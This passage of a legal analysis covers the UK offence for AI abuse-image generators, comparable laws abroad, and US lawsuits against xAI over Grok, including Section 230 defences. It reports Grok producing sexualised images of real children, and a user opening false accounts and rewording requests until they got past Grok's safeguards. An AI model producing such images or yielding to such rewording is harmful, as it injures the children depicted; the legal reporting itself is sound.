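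The same amendments extended the definition of a "thing" to services, alongside programs and electronic information. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Second Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) describes this as a clarification. The change matters for hosted models because a customer of an abuse-image website may never receive the model's files. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, welcomed it as a way to stop providers of the underlying infrastructure from evading responsibility. That overstates its effect, because a company that rents out computing power to anyone has not made or adapted its service for abuse images, even if one of its customers has.

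The word "facilitating" also broadens the offence. Many fine-tuners distribute small add-on files that work only with a base model, but such a file can still facilitate the creation of an image. A collection of training pictures arguably can too. If someone gathers ordinary photographs of one child to train a model for abuse images, the collection is electronic information that they made for that use, even though every picture in it is innocent.

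### Defences and penalties

Two defences cover people who obtain a generator innocently. One applies only to possession and protects a person who received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The other applies to possession, supply and offers to supply, and requires the accused to prove that he did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that the thing was a generator.

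The "cause to suspect" test makes conviction much easier than accessory liability does. A person who honestly believed that a model was harmless can still be convicted if its name or sample pictures should have made him suspicious. He must also prove that he had no cause to suspect, although English courts have sometimes read such rules as requiring the accused only to produce some evidence, which the prosecution must then disprove. The defence is not available for making or adapting a generator, presumably because people who do that "for use" in creating abuse images know the generator's purpose.

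Investigators, the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom have their own defences, and a separate part of the Act lets ministers authorise safety testing by companies.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. That looks low for someone who sells a model capable of producing thousands of pictures, since a customer who makes a single indecent pseudo-photograph faces up to ten. If prosecutors can prove that the seller believed his customers would use it to make such images, they can instead charge him with assisting their offences, which carries the same maximum as those offences.

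Companies can also commit the offence. If a company does so with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, that person is guilty too. Connivance means knowing about the crime and letting it happen, so a director who was only careless is not liable.

Sections 73 and 74 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* create similar offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The Northern Irish version is almost identical. The Scottish one covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs, so possessing a model adapted to make cartoon abuse images will be illegal in England but not in Scotland.

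Section 77 creates a more serious offence, which applies across the UK and carries a maximum sentence of ten years. It covers running, or helping to run, an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, so carelessness is not enough. The operator of a website that generates abuse images for paying customers could be charged with both offences.

### Does it cover general-purpose models?

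The government states in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse images, but the Act contains no exemption for developers. The factsheet's list of prohibited acts also omits "make", the first verb in the offence. A developer who trained a model from scratch to produce abuse images would plainly be guilty. The government published the factsheet twelve days after the Act became law, so a court would have little reason to treat it as evidence of what Parliament meant.

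Ordinary developers have to rely on the words "for use for", which in normal English describe a purpose, not every foreseeable use. The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 uses almost the same phrase. Its definition of an offensive weapon includes an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person". Courts have held that this covers flick knives. It does not cover ordinary kitchen knives, although manufacturers know that some buyers will stab people with them. A general-purpose image model is much more like a kitchen knife than a flick knife.

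The 1953 Act also covers any article that the person carrying it intends to use as a weapon, but section 72 has no equivalent provision. A man who downloads an ordinary model to make abuse images does not possess a generator unless he or someone else has adapted it. He commits a different offence once he makes, or tries to make, an abuse image.

A model with several purposes is a harder case. The Act does not limit the offence to models made "exclusively", or even "mainly", for child sexual abuse. Suppose a company builds a model for adult pornography and also deliberately trains it on sexual images of children to attract more customers. On a plain reading, the company is guilty, because it made the model for both uses. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, complained that the government had limited the offence to files "deliberately and exclusively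 created" for child sexual abuse. Harriet Cross, speaking for the Conservatives in the Commons committee, was closer to the text when she called the definition deliberately broad.

Ministers consistently described the offence more narrowly. Westminster Brief's *AI* records a minister telling the House of Lords in April 2025 that the offence covered models "optimised" to create abuse material. The notes to the Bill refer to models "designed to be used" for it. In March 2026 Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in charge of the Bill in the Lords, said it prohibited models "designed specifically" for the purpose. Under *Pepper v Hart* (1993), English courts may consult a minister's statements to Parliament if the statute is ambiguous and the statements are clear. These statements would help a general-purpose developer, but they would be less useful to a company with a hidden second purpose,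 since nobody asked the minister about that situation.

The best evidence comes from a vote on 2 March 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026). Kidron proposed requiring every online service, including generative AI, to assess whether people could use it to make abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on countermeasures. Her supporters assumed that the generator offence would not achieve this. Clement-Jones said that the Bill "remains silent on general-purpose models". Lord Russell called purpose-built models "the tip of the iceberg" and said that general-purpose ones were doing the damage.

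Hanson argued that Kidron's duty would duplicate the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content, and said the government would instead seek a power to extend that Act to services such as chatbots. Kidron answered that officials had been unable to tell her whether general models would be covered. The Lords rejected her amendment by 145 votes to 121. Neither side claimed that section 72 would make it a crime to supply a general-purpose model.

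Section 72 would not have applied to the Grok scandal without proof that xAI had designed or adapted Grok, at least in part, to make indecent images of children. Failing to install good safeguards would not have been enough. The Act's offence on nudification tools is stricter, because purpose depends on what a reasonable person would think and suppliers are excused only if they took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse.

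### Four suppliers

A general-purpose developer trains a model on billions of pictures and releases it for all kinds of uses, knowing that a few people will misuse it. It did not make the model to produce abuse images, so neither part of the offence applies. This should hold even if the training data accidentally included abuse images, because the offence depends on what the model is for. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Kidron argued for a duty that went beyond the offence, using Stable Diffusion as an example and citing a finding by Stanford researchers that its training data contained CSAM. If a developer's internal messages showed that managers had kept abuse images in the data because they wanted the model to produce more of them, a jury could find that this was one of the model's purposes.

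Safeguards are good evidence of this company's purpose, because a developer that spends money on blocking abuse images is unlikely to be making a model to generate them. However, safeguards are not a formal defence for the company.

A person who optimises a model for abuse images commits the offence as soon as he adapts it, even if he never generates a picture. He commits it again by keeping the adapted model and by offering it to others. If he starts from a lawful open-weight model, only his version becomes an abuse-image generator, and the original developer's copies remain legal. Labelling his version as an art tool does not protect him, because prosecutors can use his training pictures and messages to prove what he made it for.

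Fine-tuning a model on lawful adult pornography does not make it an abuse-image generator, although the model may be better at producing abuse images if someone asks for them. The developer risks liability if she aims for people who look very young, because English law goes by the main impression a picture gives. A model built to produce sexual pictures of childlike figures is built for illegal images, whatever ages she writes in the description.

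If she later learns that people are using her adult model to make abuse images but leaves it online, section 72 probably still doesn't apply, because the definition depends on what she made or adapted the model for. However, she now risks a charge of assisting her users' offences. If she then releases a new version tuned to what those users want, she has adapted it for making abuse images.

A site that stores a general-purpose or adult model does not hold a generator, so it needs no defence. If a user uploads a model optimised for making abuse images, the site is protected as long as it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. Having cause to suspect does not remove this protection, so a large hosting company is safer than an individual who passes on the same file. The Act does not require the site to search for generators. But English courts generally treat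 a person who deliberately ignores the obvious as knowing it, so a site could not safely ignore a file whose title openly refers to abuse.

This protection covers only the storage of information that users provide, and only if those users are not acting under the site's authority or control. Some hosts, such as Civitai, have let users train models through the site. A site that trained an abuse-image model at a user's request would be doing more than storing someone else's file. It would have to argue that it did not itself intend the model to make abuse images and, if charged with possessing or supplying the model, prove that it had no cause to suspect what it was. That would be difficult to prove if the site published sample pictures next to the model that revealed what it was.

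### When the offence takes effect

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but most of it comes into force only on dates that ministers set. The law firm DWF noted in its July guide to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the first regulations had brought only certain provisions into force on 29 June. These included the nudification offence but not section 72. On 25 August, sections 72 to 74 were still marked as prospective in the official statute database.

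Nobody could have been prosecuted under section 72 by then, so the police had to rely on existing offences. Once the section takes effect, it will not apply to making or selling a model before that date, but it will apply to anyone who still has a generator then, because possession continues for as long as they keep it.

### Generator offences elsewhere

Since July 2025 it has been a felony in Tennessee to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM. That law took effect before the British one, although the British government had said when it announced its plans in February 2025 that the UK would be the first country to ban these tools. The words "specifically designed" protect general-purpose developers more clearly than the British wording does, and the knowledge requirement protects careless distributors who could be liable under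 section 72. Unlike the British law, the Tennessee law faces a constitutional problem, because the First Amendment protects some of the fully synthetic images that such software can make.

Australia's federal offences cover abuse material but were not written for the models that produce it. In July 2025 Kate Chaney, an independent member of the federal parliament, introduced a bill to close that gap. People who use the internet to obtain or supply technology designed to create child abuse material would face up to 15 years in prison, three times the British maximum. The bill would also make it an offence to collect or distribute data to train such technology. Section 72 may cover the same conduct through the words "facilitating" and "information in electronic form", but Chaney's bill covers it expressly. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support, and hers had not passed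 by the end of 2025.

The European Commission's 2024 draft directive on child sexual abuse extended the definition of abuse material to instruction manuals for abusers, but contained no separate offence for image models. In June 2025, the European Parliament called for an offence covering AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse crimes. The word "primarily" would exclude the company in the earlier example, whose pornography model was also intended to produce abuse images, unless prosecutors could show that producing them was its main purpose.

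Parliament and the member states' governments were still negotiating the directive at the end of 2025. Even after they adopt it, the directive cannot create criminal liability by itself. Each country must first create its own offence, which may be broader than the directive requires.

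## Claims for damages by the people depicted

Even if a supplier goes to prison, the people depicted usually have to sue for compensation. They need only show that their claims are more likely true than not, a lower standard than prosecutors must meet. In the United States, the main lawsuit of this kind over an image generator is *Doe v. xAI*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. By early December 2026, there was no publicly known settlement or ruling on whether the claims would succeed if the alleged facts were true.

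### The allegations in *Doe v. xAI*

Three teenagers from Tennessee filed the case as a proposed class action on 16 March 2026. According to their lawyers' *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos, Sugar et al., 2026), an anonymous Instagram user warned one of the girls in December 2025 that someone she knew had posted sexual pictures of her on Discord, a chat platform. He had allegedly made them from ordinary photographs, including a yearbook picture. The server also held pictures of at least 18 other girls. Police arrested him later that month, and an investigator said he had traded the pictures for sexual images of other children.

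The March complaint alleged that he used Grok indirectly, through a phone app that relied on it, so that xAI's servers made the pictures. In July the plaintiffs amended the complaint, adding Stability AI as a defendant and alleging instead that the app relied on Stability AI's tools, Huo reports. If that is right, xAI may have had nothing to do with the original three plaintiffs' pictures. An amended complaint replaces the earlier one, but xAI can still use the March version as evidence that the plaintiffs were unsure whose model was involved.

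The case against xAI therefore depends heavily on two plaintiffs who joined in July. One is a Wyoming woman in her twenties whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph taken when she was about 11. The other, from Wisconsin, was 14 in a photograph that a classmate's adult relative allegedly put into Grok. According to Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, both men shared the results with other offenders online.

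xAI sent NCMEC one report about the Wyoming case, in February. It allegedly included the original photograph but none of the generated images. The plaintiffs also allege that xAI withheld the stepfather's IP address, which would have helped to locate him, even after investigators asked for it repeatedly. xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in July, did not respond to Huo's request for comment.

Other families have sued separately. In August Potts Law Firm (2026) announced its fourth such lawsuit against xAI, on behalf of a 16-year-old boy.

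### Producing and distributing CSAM

Two federal statutes let victims of CSAM offences sue. Under section 2255 of title 18, a person who was a victim while a minor can recover either actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. The fixed sum, called liquidated damages, spares victims from having to put a dollar value on the harm they suffered. The court can add punitive damages. Anyone harmed by a CSAM offence, whatever their age at the time, can sue under section 2252A(f), which allows compensation, punitive damages and injunctions but sets no fixed sum.

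Under both statutes the plaintiffs must prove that xAI committed a CSAM offence, but not beyond reasonable doubt. They allege that xAI produced altered images of identifiable children with intent to distribute them, sent them to users, and possessed them on its servers. *Doe v. Boland* is a helpful precedent for them, because the two children in that case each received $150,000 even though the lawyer had altered stock photographs of them only for use as courtroom exhibits.

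The images must also show sexually explicit conduct, not just nudity. Martin and colleagues argue that the software made the girls' poses sexual. But for two of the Tennessee plaintiffs, the complaint describes the pictures only from what the police told their families.

As in a prosecution, xAI's best defence is that it did not know. The lawyer in *Boland* could not claim this, because he made each picture by hand. The complaint contains plenty of evidence that xAI was generally aware of the problem. Musk and xAI promoted a "spicy" mode, and a researcher who examined 800 archived links to Grok's output found that slightly under 10 percent appeared to include CSAM. Martin and colleagues also rely on posts from Grok's account acknowledging that it had altered pictures of real children, but these are weak evidence of what anyone at xAI knew, because the chatbot generated them. The complaint's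 better evidence is an xAI employee's reply on 1 January 2026 to a user who had raised the problem of children's photographs.

But the Tennessee pictures date from 2025, so nothing learned in January can prove what xAI knew when they were made. The plaintiff from Wyoming has a stronger argument because xAI reported her stepfather's account. If Grok kept making images for that account after the report, or xAI knowingly kept the earlier ones without a legal reason, the company would find it much harder to claim it didn't know.

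She has a different problem because she was an adult when her stepfather allegedly made the images, and section 2255 is for people who were victims while minors. She can argue that the images exploit her as an 11-year-old, which is enough to make them CSAM, but the wording of section 2255 favours xAI. Section 2252A(f) avoids this difficulty, but she would have to prove the amount of her loss.

The March complaint was also inconsistent about damages, describing the $150,000 as a sum per victim but then claiming it per violation. If each of 7,000 images counted as a separate violation, one plaintiff could claim $1.05 billion. Courts have generally awarded the sum once per victim, which would still come to $150 million in a class action with 1,000 victims.

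### Benefiting from a trafficking venture

Section 1595 lets victims of sex trafficking sue anyone who knowingly benefited from taking part in a trafficking venture. A defendant that didn't know about the trafficking can still be liable if it should have known, so this claim avoids part of the problem of proving knowledge. The plaintiffs say xAI earned subscription fees from people who used Grok to make CSAM. After 8 January, when xAI restricted image generation by Grok's X account to paying users, the cheapest subscription listed in the complaint cost $30 a month.

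The trafficking claim is probably the weakest of the main claims. Trafficking a minor means recruiting, obtaining or otherwise dealing with a child who will be made to take part in a commercial sex act, meaning a sex act for which someone gives or receives something of value. The offenders may have received something of value when they traded the pictures, but the acts shown never took place. Some trial courts have applied the trafficking law to recordings of real abuse, where a child did take part in a sex act. Applying it to altered photographs would require a much broader reading of its words.

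The plaintiffs must also show that xAI took part in the venture. Selling an offender the same subscription it sells everyone else looks more like ordinary business than a joint enterprise.

### Negligence

To prove negligence, the plaintiffs must show that xAI owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their harm. The March complaint relied on California law. The amended complaint adds groups of Tennessee plaintiffs, so the court may have to apply the law of more than one state.

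In California, people generally owe a duty of care to anyone they might foreseeably injure, but not a duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court explained that the second rule applies only to defendants who did not help create the danger. The plaintiffs have the stronger argument on this point because xAI's system made the pictures, although xAI will call itself a bystander to its users' crimes.

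*Modisette v. Apple* (2018) is a less helpful precedent for plaintiffs. A driver using Apple's FaceTime video app hit a family's car and killed a child. Apple had patented a way to disable the app while a user was driving but had not installed it. A California appeals court still held that Apple owed the family no duty, partly because of the burden such a duty would place on phone makers. The comparison is imperfect because FaceTime only distracted the driver, whereas Grok allegedly produced the harmful images itself.

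To show a lack of reasonable care, Martin and colleagues list the industry's usual safeguards, such as filtering sexual content out of training data, screening requests, checking finished pictures and red-teaming, and allege that xAI used none of them. That allegation goes too far, because in the same complaint they list written instructions to the model as a standard safeguard and concede that Grok's appear to forbid CSAM. They also exaggerate how careful xAI's competitors were. Huo reports that Google and OpenAI also updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis, though both companies' chatbots refused such a request when NPR tried it in 2026. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that xAI used no safeguards, because they can win by showing that its safeguards were worse than a reasonable company's would have been.

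The type of harm is another difficulty. The plaintiffs describe anxiety, nightmares and damage to their reputations, but no physical injury, and courts have long been cautious about negligence claims for emotional distress alone. California allows some such claims if the distress is serious and the defendant owed a duty directly to the victim. The girls' lawyers argue that such a duty exists because the child in the photograph is obviously the person who would be hurt.

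### Putting a number on reasonable care

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, a defendant should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the harm (L), or B < P × L.

The numbers in this example are invented. A service edits 10 million photographs a year, and one edit in 100,000 produces a sexual image of a real child, which makes 100 images. Suppose each image causes $150,000 of harm, the same amount as the federal liquidated damages. A filter that stops 90 of the images prevents $13.5 million of harm. If the filter costs $2 million a year, the company is negligent if it doesn't use it.

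A second filter stops 9 of the remaining 10 images and so prevents $1.35 million of harm. If it also costs $2 million, including the cost of blocking lawful pictures by mistake, the company does not have to install it under the formula. But if each image does $300,000 of harm, the second filter prevents $2.7 million of harm and the company has to install it.

The result depends on the monetary value of the harm, which nobody can measure because sexual images of children have no lawful market price and the harm continues for as long as people trade copies. The Tennessee plaintiffs expect to receive a notice from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children each time their images appear in a criminal case, possibly for the rest of their lives.

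The probability is also hard to estimate, because offenders look for the tool that refuses the fewest requests. A company with average safeguards could become their first choice just because its competitors improved theirs. And most of the images are never discovered, so a company cannot calculate the rate from complaints.

There is also disagreement about what the burden includes. Martin and colleagues claim that a model able to make any sexual images cannot be prevented from making CSAM, so the only safe course is to block all sexual images. If so, the burden includes the loss of xAI's entire business in adult images, which is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that xAI could have prevented the harm at minimal cost. Including that loss also makes the formula seem unsuitable, since a company could then weigh adults' entertainment against the abuse of children's images. Criminal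 law does not allow anyone to knowingly produce CSAM, even if the benefits are large.

California judges ask juries what a reasonably careful company would have done, and normally don't require them to calculate anything. Jurors can therefore take the view that some harms call for more protection than their monetary value suggests.

### Failures to report

The March complaint argued that xAI was automatically negligent because it broke the federal law on reporting CSAM to NCMEC. Lieff Cabraser adds that, by early 2026, NCMEC had found that police could not use 90 percent of xAI's reports because the reports left out information about the user.

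That looks bad for xAI but may not be a breach, because the statute leaves most of a report's contents to the provider's discretion. Another provision shields providers from lawsuits over how they carry out their reporting duties, unless they acted intentionally, maliciously or with certain kinds of recklessness. xAI's alleged silence after investigators asked for the IP address is more damaging, especially if they had a warrant or subpoena. Even then, the delay can only have caused harm that occurred after it began.

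### Defective design

To win a strict liability claim, the plaintiffs have to prove that Grok is a product and that a defect in its design harmed them, but not that xAI was careless. They don't need to have been customers, because California has let bystanders bring such claims since the 1960s.

The state has two tests for a design defect, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978):

- Under the **consumer-expectations test**, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or foreseeable way.
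- Under the **risk-benefit test**, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm is, and whether a safer design was feasible and at what cost.

The consumer-expectations test works best for things people understand from everyday life. Most people would expect an app from a large company to refuse to undress a child. But xAI could argue that few people know what image filters can achieve, and that courts should apply the risk-benefit test to technically complex designs.

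The risk-benefit test probably suits the plaintiffs better. Once they show that the design caused their injury, xAI has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The plaintiffs can also point to competitors' generators that block sexual requests to show that a safer design was feasible. xAI would have to defend the value of a mode that makes sexual pictures from photographs of real people, which is much harder than defending image generators in general.

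xAI can first deny that Grok is a product at all. Product liability law grew up around physical goods such as cars and machinery. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It suggested, however, that software which fails to do what it was designed for might be one.

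The leading AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother blamed a chatbot company for her son's death, and a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claim. The judge treated the app as a product where the claim concerned its design, but not where it concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. The decision does not bind judges in California, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

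Applying that distinction to Grok is awkward because the harm comes from a picture, which is expression. The plaintiffs should therefore focus on the features around the picture, such as accepting a child's photograph for sexual editing without any check, which is a design choice just as leaving the guard off a saw is. Strict product liability usually covers bodily injury and property damage, and courts may refuse to extend it to distress alone.

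European claimants will soon have fewer of these problems. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and medically recognised psychological harm. Claimants will still need to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. A private person can sue over one only if they suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else, as the children in the pictures did.

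A public right is harder to identify. Each child has a right not to appear in such images, but these are individual rights. Martin and colleagues therefore argue that AI-generated CSAM harms society by making abuse seem normal and drawing people into offending. They rely on a paper by Ó Ciardha and colleagues that offers limited evidence for both claims.

Courts also disagree about using nuisance law against manufacturers. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance does not cover the sale of lawful products. In 2017 a California appeals court had accepted a nuisance claim against companies that promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The plaintiffs have evidence of promotion too, since Musk advertised Grok's ability to make sexual content, but promoting sexual images of adults is not the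 same as promoting CSAM. The claim is attractive to the plaintiffs because they want better safeguards as well as money, and a court can order a company to remove the danger for everyone.

### Does the user's crime break the chain?

The plaintiffs have to show that xAI's conduct was a substantial factor in their harm. xAI could argue that a determined offender would have used another tool. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), the Wyoming plaintiff alleges that her stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. If she can prove this, she has a good answer to xAI's argument, because the weak safeguards made a difference. Open-weight models would still have been available to him, but they take more effort to set up, and he might not have made 7,000 images with one.

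Conduct that causes harm can still be too remote from it for liability. Courts sometimes treat another person's deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which relieves the defendant of liability. American courts usually make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a storage company that leaves its doors unlocked can't avoid liability by blaming the thief, because the locks were there to keep thieves out.

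The California Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), where a radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing the driver. The court held the station liable because its contest had made reckless driving foreseeable. The teenagers in that case were careless, but the exception also covers serious crimes.

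Filters against CSAM exist to stop people who want to make it. If xAI had a duty to install good filters, a user's attempt to make CSAM does little to excuse xAI for not having them. The argument over causation therefore depends largely on whether xAI had that duty.

The user's crime could still reduce what xAI pays. In California, a defendant who was merely negligent pays only its own share of the damages for emotional distress. If a jury awarded $1 million for distress and put 80 percent of the blame on the user and the rest on xAI, xAI would owe $200,000. The victim would have to collect the other $800,000 from the user, who may be in prison, bankrupt or dead. If xAI violated the federal CSAM statute, a victim who qualifies under section 2255 could instead recover the fixed $150,000 from the company without proving the value of her distress.

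### The class action over sexual deepfakes

A separate lawsuit in the same court covers sexual images, mainly of adults, that Grok made without the consent of the people depicted. A woman from South Carolina filed it in January 2026 after Grok altered a photograph she had posted of herself clothed on X and published the result. She sought to represent everyone in the United States depicted in such an image. Four people are now suing under pseudonyms, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. One of them alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise photographs of her as a child.

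People depicted only as adults cannot use the CSAM statutes. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists the original claims, which included design defect, negligence, nuisance, defamation, intrusion into private affairs and misuse of a person's likeness. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and an X user who can see the request above the picture knows that the picture is fake. California's statute on likenesses provides for damages of at least $750, but it covers using someone's likeness in products or advertising, or to sell things. Grok put the plaintiffs' likenesses into pictures that users requested, which a court may not treat as a commercial use by xAI.

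The case has mostly been about procedure so far. xAI first tried to make the plaintiffs reveal their names. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a judge refused in July, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable. xAI then asked to move the case to Texas, because X's terms have required users to sue there since November 2024. It said that the three plaintiffs who use X had clicked "Got it" on a notice of the new terms. Their lawyers replied that xAI had not shown what the sign-up screens looked like. xAI also wanted the case paused during related criminal proceedings.

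On 28 September 2026 the judge refused to pause the deepfake suit against xAI or transfer it to another court, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The case continues in California, but the ruling does not decide whether xAI is liable. Similar requests are likely in other cases, because the user who made the images often faces criminal charges and federal law can require a child's civil suit to wait for the criminal case.

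Both class actions still need a judge's permission to proceed on behalf of a class. xAI's design decisions affected everyone in the same way, which favours a single case, at least for an order to change the system. Damages are more difficult because a court would have to decide for each person whether the picture was explicit enough, whether the person is recognisable and how badly they suffered. The class in the March version of *Doe v. xAI* covered any "sexualized" image of a child, so it included people whose pictures are not CSAM under federal law. Many members may not know that an image of them exists.

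Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, this one over the material xAI allegedly used to train Grok.

### xAI's lawsuits against users

On 14 July 2026, the day the plaintiffs expanded *Doe v. xAI*, xAI sued a 67-year-old South Carolina man in a Texas federal court. He had already been arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI wants damages and a permanent court order against him. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the suit is thought to be the first by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced.

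xAI's theory is that the user is responsible because he manipulated the tool. It alleges that he opened accounts under false identities and kept rewording his requests until they got past Grok's safeguards. Deepfake Watch notes that xAI stresses how often Grok refused him, so as to put the blame on his persistence and not on the model's design.

xAI's claim against the man is for breach of contract. The company's terms of service forbid sexualising children and include an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover xAI's losses from claims over their use of Grok. Techdirt reports that xAI wants the man to pay for any lawsuits his victims might bring against the company.

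An indemnity would not stop those victims from suing xAI, because they never agreed to the company's terms. It would only let xAI try to recover the money from the user afterwards, and few individuals could pay for a large class action. It may not cover xAI's own negligence, because Texas courts enforce such a promise only if the contract specifically includes it, and the clause that Techdirt quotes does not mention xAI's negligence.

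The user must also have accepted the terms. In August, a California federal judge in an unrelated privacy case found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give clear enough notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The Texas court does not have to follow that ruling, but the man's lawyers could make the same argument.

xAI has used its terms against someone who says she is a victim, too. After a woman sued it in New York in January over sexualised images of her, xAI sued her in Texas for breaching the clause on where users may sue. She has called this "jurisdictional bullying", and in August xAI asked the court to let its case continue, Law360 reports. This lawsuit is about where her claim belongs and gives no reason why users should bear the blame for the images.

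xAI's suit against the South Carolina man may also help the people suing xAI. The company wrote that it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports in 2026, which shows that it took the problem seriously but also that it knew how large the problem was. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* dates the alleged misuse to between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026. The last five of those ten weeks came after X announced tighter limits on Grok. If Grok kept refusing the man's requests, his victims' lawyers will want to know why he still had an account.

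## Immunity for user content and free-speech defences

A victim who proves harm, carelessness and causation can still lose in an American court, because two defences don't depend on how careful the company was. Section 230 of the Communications Act, enacted in 1996, protects online services from liability for information that others provide. The First Amendment limits both what legislatures may ban and what courts may award damages for. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, reported that the Tennessee teenagers' case against xAI could show how far Section 230's protection extends.

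### The three conditions of Section 230

Congress wanted websites to be able to delete offensive posts without becoming responsible for every post they missed. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, protects a defendant who meets three conditions:

1. The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which broadly means a service that gives multiple users access to a server.
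2. The lawsuit treats the defendant as the "publisher or speaker" of some information. Courts usually look at what the defendant would have had to do to avoid liability. If it would have had to check, edit or remove content, the claim treats it as a publisher.
3. Another "information content provider" supplied the information.

A hosted model easily meets the first condition. An open-weight developer may not, because a model on a user's laptop involves no server.

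Plaintiffs try to get around the second condition by suing over a product's design. This worked in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where parents blamed their sons' fatal car crash on a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because it did not depend on anything a user had posted. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the same court rejected design claims by a man who as a boy had met abusers through a dating app, because the harm came from messages between users.

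The third condition matters most for generated images. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A picture can therefore have two providers, and a service that is one of them has no immunity for it.

### Helping to create the content

The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), also from the Ninth Circuit. A website for finding flatmates made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then used the answers to filter the listings. Two fair-housing groups sued it for discrimination. The court held that the site had no immunity for the questions or the filtering, because it had built these allegedly illegal features itself. It did have immunity for any discriminatory wishes that users typed into an open comments box.

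The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the material-contribution test, which many courts have adopted. Under this test, a service loses immunity if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, but keeps it if it only supplied a neutral tool. In one case, Google kept its immunity even though its software had trimmed spaces and changed fonts in a search result that allegedly defamed someone. In another, a website that sold people's phone records lost its immunity because it had paid researchers to obtain them.

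*Roommates.com* also gives an example that closely fits nudification. If a user writes that someone "did not steal the artwork" and the website deletes "not", the website has turned an innocent message into a libel, so it has no immunity. A service that receives an ordinary photograph of a clothed child and returns a sexual one has made a comparable change, although in the court's example the user hadn't asked for the change.

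A defendant that loses immunity can still win the case. Roommates.com did in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that the housing discrimination laws don't cover the choice of a flatmate.

### Does the picture come from the user or the model?

The best argument for immunity is that the user chooses the illegal subject. A generator produces nothing until someone prompts it, and the same process that makes an illegal picture for one person makes a birthday card for another. On this view, a prompt box is like the open comments box on Roommates.com. The Congressional Research Service adds a second version, in which the output rearranges other people's training data, much like the search suggestions that two trial courts have held immune.

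The comments box on Roommates.com is a poor comparison for an image generator, because the site displayed what users had typed. The claims against xAI concern the generated images, not the words in the prompts. A prompt may be one sentence long, while the model supplies the body, the pose and every other visible detail, including whatever makes the picture sexually explicit. The user may well be the main culprit, as he is under German law, but the company loses immunity here if it is even partly responsible for the image.

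The training-data argument, that a model's output is other people's information, is awkward for image companies because they tell copyright courts that their models do not store the pictures they learned from. Stability AI successfully argued this in London. A Daily Journal article cites law professor Eugene Volokh's answer to the same argument about text, which is that all human speech rearranges words people have met before, yet people are still liable for defamation.

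Section 230 expressly covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." Justice Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that generating new content goes beyond these functions. Crowell & Moring's *Section 230 Reform* names him among several public figures who think generative AI falls outside the immunity. The statute's two main sponsors have said the same, though none of these remarks binds a court.

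Whether immunity applies is less clear for some uses of AI. If a user uploads an existing abuse image and the software only sharpens it, the image was already illegal, and the company's position resembles Google's with the fonts. This could matter in practice because, excluding Amazon's reports, users who put existing CSAM into AI tools without a text prompt were the largest group in NCMEC's 2025 figures.

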